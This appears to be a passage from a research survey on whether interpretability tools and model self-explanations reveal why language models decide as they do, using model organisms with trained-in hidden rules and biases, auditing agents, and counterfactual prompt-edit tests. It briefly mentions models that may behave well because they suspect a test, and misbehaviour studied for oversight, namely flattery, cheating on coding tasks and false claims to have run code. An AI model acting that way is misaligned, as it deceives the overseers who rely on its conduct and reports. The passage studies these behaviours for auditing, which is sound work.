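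Asking a damaged model for its reasons may not produce a useful answer, even if an undamaged model could give one. However, the models that regained the most chat quality did not become noticeably easier to understand through questioning.

### The logit lens on less damaged models

Wang and colleagues also repeated Pando's main test on both sets of models, using nine methods for predicting the decisions. For each rule, they compared the change in each method's accuracy with the changes in the model's four scores. They found a robust link only for the logit lens, where changes in the four scores explained 25% of the variation in accuracy gains, beyond what tree depth explained. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general knowledge and chat quality.

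One model's rule depended on brand, number of seats and price, and it usually refused to buy BMWs. In four of five runs with logit lens output from the original Pando version, the agent found only a price rule, and these rules were 56% accurate. In four of five runs with output from the retrained version, it found a rule combining brand and price, and these rules were 74% to 77% accurate. In the six examples where the model refused a BMW, "BMW" appeared among the lens's top ten tokens 64 times across the layers, up from 13 before retraining.

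Comparing two models with the same rule avoids a misleading correlation. Among the original Pando models, even the agent that saw only ten decisions did better on models with well-preserved abilities, although it had no access to those abilities. This happened because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage when a model learns them. Some of Pando's trees were simpler than their depth suggests, because their randomly chosen answers made some questions irrelevant. For 10 of the 20 trees of depth 2, a rule about a single field gave the same decisions on all 100 cars used in the test. In the comparison before and after retraining, the performance of the agent that saw only the decisions was not linked to how well abilities were preserved, as expected.

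The finding is still a correlation, and it holds for one of nine methods. It concerns which models improved most, so it doesn't mean that the logit lens became a good tool overall.

### Traces of the training data

Fine-tuning can also make a model unrealistically easy to interpret. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 model organisms and their original models on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and averaged the differences. They then decoded the averages with Patchscopes and added them to the trained model's activations to see how its writing changed. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the decoded words included "Culinary".

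An AI agent with these results identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without them, which could send each model 50 prompts, did so for 39%. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking all the time, whatever the text is about. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained model's activation *h* along the trace with its value in the original model:

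*h* + [(*h*₀ − *h*) · *u*] *u*,

where *h*₀ is the original model's activation and *u* is the direction of the trace, scaled to length 1. In all three models tested, this made the training text harder to predict, and in two of them it made unrelated text easier to predict. As a null control, they used differences between random pairs of the original model's activations, which had almost no effect on the training text.

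A trace like this is more useful for discovering a hidden topic than for explaining a decision. In a fine-tuned loan model, it might reveal the word "loan", which is already in the prompt, but not whether income or the guarantor led to the approval. Pando's models also showed very little trace of their training, since only 1.4% of the words decoded from them were related to it. So traces are unlikely to explain why relevance patching did well in Pando.

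Training data can leak into a model's writing too. Some AuditBench models learned their behaviour from invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 completions from the Qwen-based versions, and 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41% were responses to prompts unrelated to AI, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as fact. Leaks would help any tool that collects a lot of the model's writing, including the one that did best in AuditBench. It is unclear how much they helped that tool, because AuditBench's main results come from Llama-based models.

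### Where training stores the rule

There is less evidence about where trained-in rules are stored. Minder and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that fine-tuning mostly changes later layers and strengthens existing circuits. Atkinson and colleagues' models reported their preferences much better when training stored those preferences in early layers. If fine-tuning tends to store a rule in later layers than ordinary training would, tests on model organisms will underestimate how well ordinary models can report their reasons.

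Pando's training changed only two sets of weights in each layer, both in the attention mechanism. One helps determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, and the other determines what information it takes from them. Since circuit tracing doesn't explain attention, it may be unable to trace part of each rule. A model that learned its rule in ordinary training, which can change every weight, might be easier to trace.

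### Merging a trained model with the original

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair damage after training by averaging the weights of the trained and original models:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*ₜ

Here *W*₀ is the original weights, *W*ₜ is the trained weights, and *q* runs from 0 (the original model) to 1 (the fully trained one). With a low-rank adapter, *W*ₜ = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*, so the formula simplifies to

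*W* = *W*₀ + *q* (*α*/*r*) *BA*.

Merging therefore just turns down the strength of the adapter. It is useful if the model's other abilities recover before the trained-in behaviour fades.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B models that each had one of three medical biases. Some diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence, some chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and others chose low doses for Asian patients. The training data also included similar questions about other patients, paired with unbiased answers, to teach the models to apply the bias selectively. Of 603 candidate models, 163 showed the bias often enough in the intended cases and rarely enough in the others.

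This table shows their average accuracy on general medical questions, relative to the original model.

| Bias | Trained on target answers | Trained on preferences | Trained on preferences, then merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 74.1% | 87.5% | 92.1% |
| Race | 89.1% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Gender | 79.1% | 96.0% | 96.9% |

Most of the improvement came from preference training. Merging added a little for two of the biases and gave the best average across all the measures for all three. In one age-biased model, reducing *q* to 0.8 did not weaken the bias, but reducing it to 0.6 made the bias too weak to meet the standard.

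### An audit of the medical models

An AI auditor then tried to discover each model's bias. It started with ten of the model's answers and could ask further questions. In some versions of the test, it could also use one of three internal tools:

- Honesty steering adds a direction associated with honest answers to the activations.
- The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers.
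- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active internal features.

The auditor found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily because the models disclosed some biases more often than others in the reasoning they wrote before answering. When a model gave a biased answer, its reasoning explicitly relied on the patient's race 79% of the time, gender 44% of the time and age only 9% of the time. The researchers trained only the answers, not the reasoning, so these rates show how readily the models disclosed a trained-in bias when they had not been trained to disclose or hide it. Stated explanations would therefore have looked fairly reliable in a test using only the race bias, but nearly useless in one using only the age bias.

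All three internal tools helped the auditor with the race bias, but honesty steering made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. In one case, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium. The auditor then suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age.

The results for these models do not confirm that better-preserved models are easier to read. Among the models with a race bias, those with higher medical accuracy produced more relevant words in the Jacobian lens (correlation 0.49). Among those with a gender or age bias, the models with better chat quality produced fewer relevant words (correlations −0.40 and −0.49, respectively).

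### The same behaviour taught in seven ways

A tool that works on one model organism may fail on another with the same behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) taught two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven training methods for each behaviour. The most realistic put examples into the preference data from OLMo's original training. The other six fine-tuned a finished model on preferences, example conversations or invented documents, each with or without unrelated text.

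They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. For example, the five OLMo models in the table below mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of their answers to military questions, compared with 21% for the original model. The table shows the average probability that the logit lens gave to words related to the behaviour, at the best of three layers.

| Training method | Lens applied to the difference from the original model | Lens applied to the trained model alone |
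|---|---|---|
| Preferences, in OLMo's original training | 3.4% | 0.08% |
| Preferences, with unrelated text | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| Preferences only | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| Conversations, with unrelated text | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| Conversations only | 68.7% | 0.02% |

With access to the original model, the lens worked 20 times better on the easiest model than on the hardest. Without that access, the order of the models was roughly reversed and the probabilities were tiny.

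Szablewski and colleagues also tried steering, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Results varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. The realistic method often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. With sparse autoencoders on unrelated prompts, only one of 12 models scored above the estimated noise level. The best layer also varied, with steering working better in the middle of the network for Italian food and near the end for submarines.

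Retraining the baking models on the same data in a different order barely changed the results, so the differences between methods were probably not due to chance. Minder and colleagues had found that adding unrelated text greatly reduced the trace, but it did not reliably make models harder to read. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. In the medical models, Wang and colleagues found that mixing in chat data also made the reasoning text less natural every time.

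Distillation, which trains a fresh model on text written by a model organism, had a much clearer effect. An AI investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in distilled models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. When the text came from a model trained on preferences, the rate was 5.6%. The distilled models showed the behaviour about as often as the directly trained ones, so a tool's success on ordinary model organisms may depend on features of the training data that are unrelated to the model's behaviour.

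### Failing a simplified test

A simplified test might still be informative when tools fail it. If a sparse autoencoder can't reveal a one-word rule in a small model, it seems unlikely to reveal why a bank's model reached its decision on a long application. Szablewski and colleagues similarly note that several tools did poorly "even in the easier, diffing setting", where the original model is available for comparison. Arcadia Alignment describe the reverse case, in which a safety technique that works on an unusually severe model organism should also work on milder ones.

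A tool's poor results on a model organism show that it would do at least as badly on an ordinary model only if the model organism is at least as easy to interpret. It often should be, because the rule is short, researchers have the original model for comparison, and fine-tuning may leave a trace. But Pando didn't give its tools the original model, fine-tuning left almost no trace in its models, and its training damaged them. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this damage made some models harder to interpret with the logit lens, so the lens's poor results in Pando don't show that it would do at least as badly on an undamaged model.

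Other evidence for this doubt is weaker. Wang and colleagues also analysed 19 of the OLMo models and found that those with more general knowledge had higher logit lens scores when the lens was applied to the trained model alone (correlation 0.76). These scores are the tiny probabilities in the last column of the table, and Szablewski and colleagues estimate that they are no higher than noise.

Damage could also make a successful tool look better than it is. Among the retrained Pando models, relevance patching tended to improve less, or get worse, in those whose chat quality recovered most. This result was not statistically significant after correcting for testing nine methods, but it is a reason to repeat the comparison before relying on Pando's ranking.

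Researchers can partly address these problems by teaching models the same rule in several ways, making sure the models follow it equally reliably, and checking whether a tool's results stay the same. This would show whether a result depends on the training method, but not how hard ordinary models are to interpret, because they have no known rule to score the tool's answers against.

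## Checks on ordinary models whose rule nobody knows

A bank can test an ordinary loan model's explanations even though nobody knows the model's decision rule, because the explanations imply how the model should treat other applicants. If the model writes that it declined an applicant because of low income, it should be more likely to approve a similar applicant who earns more, and the bank can run that second application to check. The necessity and sufficiency scores measured this for reasons chosen from a fixed list. Researchers have since extended the idea to free-text explanations, to mistakes that models make with real users, and to experiments on activations.

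### Predicting decisions about similar cases

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other decisions. The observer is another language model, called the predictor. It sees a question, the tested model's answer and a similar new question, and guesses how the tested model will answer the new one. It guesses once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, then

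normalised simulatability gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 new loan decisions right without explanations and 79 right with them. The gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, so the explanations produced 30% of the possible improvement. A gain of 1 means every prediction was right with the explanations, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

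The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The questions asked, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whether a self-driving car should swerve. In most datasets, the new question in each pair described another real record that differed in at most two fields. This avoids the implausible combinations that editing a single field can create. The table shows results for six of the models, averaged over five predictors.

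| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

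Explanations from each of the 18 models improved predictions on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. Gains rose with size among the Qwen models but not among the proprietary ones. They also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas about cars. On those dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse, with a gain of −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version.

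An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors get the new answer wrong after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight and explained that, with equal numbers at risk, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

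Some failures occur because a model that gives different answers on different runs can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest gain possible given this random variation. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose actual gain was 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall in both models.

### How much another model's explanation would help

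Explanations can also help by making predictors less likely to expect a change that doesn't happen. When the tested model's answer stayed the same, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Any confident argument for the original answer might have had the same effect, whether or not it described how the model decides.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

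| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the replacements, which came from models that had not made the decisions, still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what the predictors learned was therefore not specific to the model under test.

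Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged self-knowledge. It could also arise because model families hold different general views about, say, how much age matters in heart disease. A model that wrote down its general views would help others predict its decisions, even if it had no access to how it made any particular decision.

The choice of predictor matters too. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. In the test sets, the classifier was wrong half the time, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors given only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so they shared many of the classifier's mistakes, and explanations added little.

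The researchers then hid the category names behind labels such as "Class_1". The explanations that scored best on this test revealed the hidden names but did not explain how the classifier works. The normalised gain is less vulnerable to both problems, because it subtracts the accuracy reached without explanations and the predictor is given the original answer in both conditions.

### Finding unexpected behaviour and testing its cause

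Medical records and moral dilemmas are tidy inputs with two possible answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, wanted to test explanations of what models do in ordinary conversations. They built CHIVE, an automated system that works in four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and pick out unexpected behaviour.
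3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. Have a separate judge check how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually said 2 to 9. The investigator suspected the parameter names and changed them:

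| Parameter names | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| max and min | 87% |
| max and offset | 7% |
| a and min | 17% |
| a and b | 3% |

The model made the mistake mainly when both names were present, and replacing either one nearly eliminated it. The interaction formula used earlier for income and guarantors gives 0.87 − 0.17 − 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.66, close to the 1 expected from a pure "and" rule. Adding a comment that explained what the two numbers do reduced the error only to 73%.

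Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the investigator's written explanations probably omit causes or get them partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and drop the cases in between. The false claims are hard to spot because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing.

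### Adding tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read activations help an AI agent judge these claims. The agent saw the conversation and the claim, and could make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle answers questions about the activations in a chosen part of the conversation.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at each chosen token.
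- A sparse autoencoder lists the 15 most active internal features at each chosen token, with a description of each.

The table shows the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the agent rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
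|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two tools clearly made Gemini's worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. It also stayed the same when the researchers allowed more tool calls or had another AI agent work on improving the prompts overnight.

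The agents used the tools. With each tool, Opus changed its verdict on roughly a tenth of the claims, but the good and bad changes largely cancelled out. In one of the bad changes, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video site, and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural-language autoencoder described the activations in terms of famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

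The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). It contained weaker hints of a causal link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding those hints to the predictions made from the conversation alone raised AUROC by 0.001, so they mostly repeated what the agent could already read in the conversation.

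The same kinds of tools had helped in tests on models with trained-in behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools detected traces of the narrow training, which do not appear in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt, along with many other things the model represents.

Internal tools could still be useful despite these results. The researchers excluded patching and steering because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. They also didn't test gradient-based tools, the only internal tools that reliably helped in Pando. The test also favours methods that need only the text, because every cause in it can be edited in the prompt.

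*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post by the CHIVE team, discusses cases where such edits are difficult. For example, a model might avoid a harmful action because it suspects a test, and researchers may be unable to write a scenario realistic enough to remove the suspicion. Activation readings could be more useful there. Anthropic already uses activation-reading tools in its published safety assessments, but the post recommends treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive evidence.

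### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368.

They then tested both models on a different kind of question. Some prompts included the user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute, and others included a cue in an exam question, such as a professor's supposed answer. The models had to say whether removing the opinion or cue would change their answer. In the table, "detected" is the share of real influences the model recognised, and "false alarms" is the share of harmless cues it wrongly said had influenced it.

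| Who answered | User's opinion, detected / false alarms | Exam cue, detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% / 9% | 83% / 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% / 12% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% / 0% | 19% / 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% / 0% | 45% / 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% / 3% | 62% / 3% |

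Before training, the small model answered yes to almost every question and the large one answered no. Both improved after training, even though the training didn't include this kind of question, but the large model still missed most of the influences. On new CHIVE claims, including some from simulated safety tests, both scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus, a separate model that was given only the conversation.

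Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The trained explanations helped weak predictors judge the claims but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific causes and were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found gains. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that decisions about structured records may be easier to explain than odd behaviour in long conversations.

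### Training models to predict experiments on their activations

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) went further and trained models to predict experiments on activations as well as inputs. They used three tasks:

- **Input ablation:** the prompt is an exam question followed by a hint such as "Hint: A". The trained model predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.
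- **Activation patching:** the prompt is an unfinished fact, such as "Paris is the capital of", with five possible answers. The trained model predicts what would happen if activations from a matching prompt about Rome replaced the originals at one token, across a block of layers.
- **Describing internal features:** the trained model receives a direction from a sparse autoencoder and describes the text that activates it.

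For the last two tasks, the researchers inserted the activation or direction into the trained model's input as if it were a word. The correct answers for ablation and patching came from running the experiments, and those for internal features came from an existing collection of automatically written descriptions.

The table shows how often the whole prediction was right. For internal features, it shows how closely the description matched the existing one, as rated out of 100 by another language model.

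| Task and model being explained | Trained on itself | Other model trained on it | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input ablation, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Input ablation, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |
| Activation patching, Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Activation patching, Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
| Internal features, Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |

Training made a large difference in every task, and each model explained itself better than the other model explained it. For internal features, copying the description of the most similar direction in the training data scored 58.5, lower than the trained model, so the model had learned to do more than look up the nearest training example.

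Each model learned to explain its original behaviour, but training could have changed that behaviour. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour while penalising changes to that behaviour, which still shifted slightly. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% and 82% of the time in two tests of deference to the user, and 63% of the time in a test of refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. So a model's explanations can reflect small changes in its behaviour, even when the training answers describe the old behaviour.

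### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of self-explanation to privileged access. Their results also suggest a simpler cause, that a model may describe its own internal features well mainly because they are in a familiar format. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar activations, scored 77.0 at describing Llama-3.1-8B's features, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a translation between the two models' activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar argument by Song and colleagues, that models are better at predicting models similar to them and that every model is most similar to itself.

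Other tests have found that models have no advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on CHIVE claims about themselves and about each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Li and colleagues had found a clear advantage with the same two models on the narrower hint task. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that models may need more data before the effects appear across many kinds of behaviour.

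*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 predicted models' behaviour better than the models themselves did when both were given the same record of the models' past behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another negative result, that models guess the randomness setting used to generate their own text no better than the setting used for another model's.

The newest positive result comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role, partly with questions made by CHIVE's method. The tests covered misbehaviour such as flattery, cheating on programming tasks and false claims to have run code. Two larger outside models trained on the same data did much worse. But an untrained outside model that read the conversations scored 0.828, well above both,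 so they may just have been poor judges.

| Source | What the test measured | Model itself | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Normalised gain from explanations | 30% to 36% | 28% to 33% |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of removing a hint, Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Effect of editing a prompt | No better | No worse |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | Correlation of predicted and actual behaviour | 0.19 | 0.28 |
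| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | AUROC for detecting misbehaviour | 0.907 | 0.647 and 0.684 (trained), 0.828 (untrained) |

A bank can't assume from this evidence that its loan model can explain its own decisions better than a strong outside model that reads the application and the answer.

### When another method supplies the right answers

A model trained to match an interpretability method's output learns the method's mistakes along with its findings. Suppose the bank trained its loan model to report SHAP values. If the model worked like the sequential program, it would learn to attribute its decisions about high-income applicants partly to their guarantors, even though it never checks them. The bank would score these reports as perfect because they matched the SHAP values.

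The problem is clearest for descriptions of internal features. Li and colleagues had a person examine 100 of the trained model's descriptions that had received the lowest rating. Only about 27% were clear errors. In about 44% the existing description was wrong or vague, in 11% the rating was wrong, and in 18% the feature was active too rarely to describe well. One feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly described these as comparisons or contrasts, but the existing description called them technical terms about computing.

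A second measure checks how well a description predicts where the internal feature is active, rather than comparing descriptions with each other. The trained model's descriptions scored 45.1, slightly higher than the 43.3 for the existing descriptions it learned from. The check isn't fully independent, because the model that turns descriptions into predictions also learned from automatically written descriptions.

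This problem affects ablation and patching results less, because they are measurements rather than interpretations. But they show only the effect of one kind of intervention, so if a backup component hides the effect of a patch, the trained model learns to report that the patch has no effect. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes settings, people must always check such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods.

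### Right predictions with the wrong internal route

The normalised gain can't distinguish the two loan programs either. If the explanation of the sequential program described the parallel one instead, a predictor could still work out every decision, and the gain would be 1. Karvonen and colleagues accordingly define an explanation as a testable claim about behaviour, not an account of internal computation.

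An explanation can also predict a model's answers well while omitting something that influenced them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that written reasoning may leave out a hint that influenced the answer and still contain enough detail for an observer to reproduce that answer.

Training a model to predict itself doesn't remove the gap. Singh and colleagues describe a shortcut called self-simulation, in which a model works out the answer it would give and gets the requested property from that answer. A model asked whether its exam answer would change without the hint could solve the question again while ignoring the hint and compare the two answers. It would be right about the change without having any information about how the hint affected the original computation.

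Even when a model makes predictions about activations, it may rely little on the activations themselves. When Li and colleagues withheld the inserted activation from Qwen3-8B in the patching task, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still higher than the 54.1% that Llama-3.1-8B reached when it was given the activation. Qwen could apparently make most of its correct predictions from the prompt and the location of the patch, perhaps because it had learned which locations usually matter.
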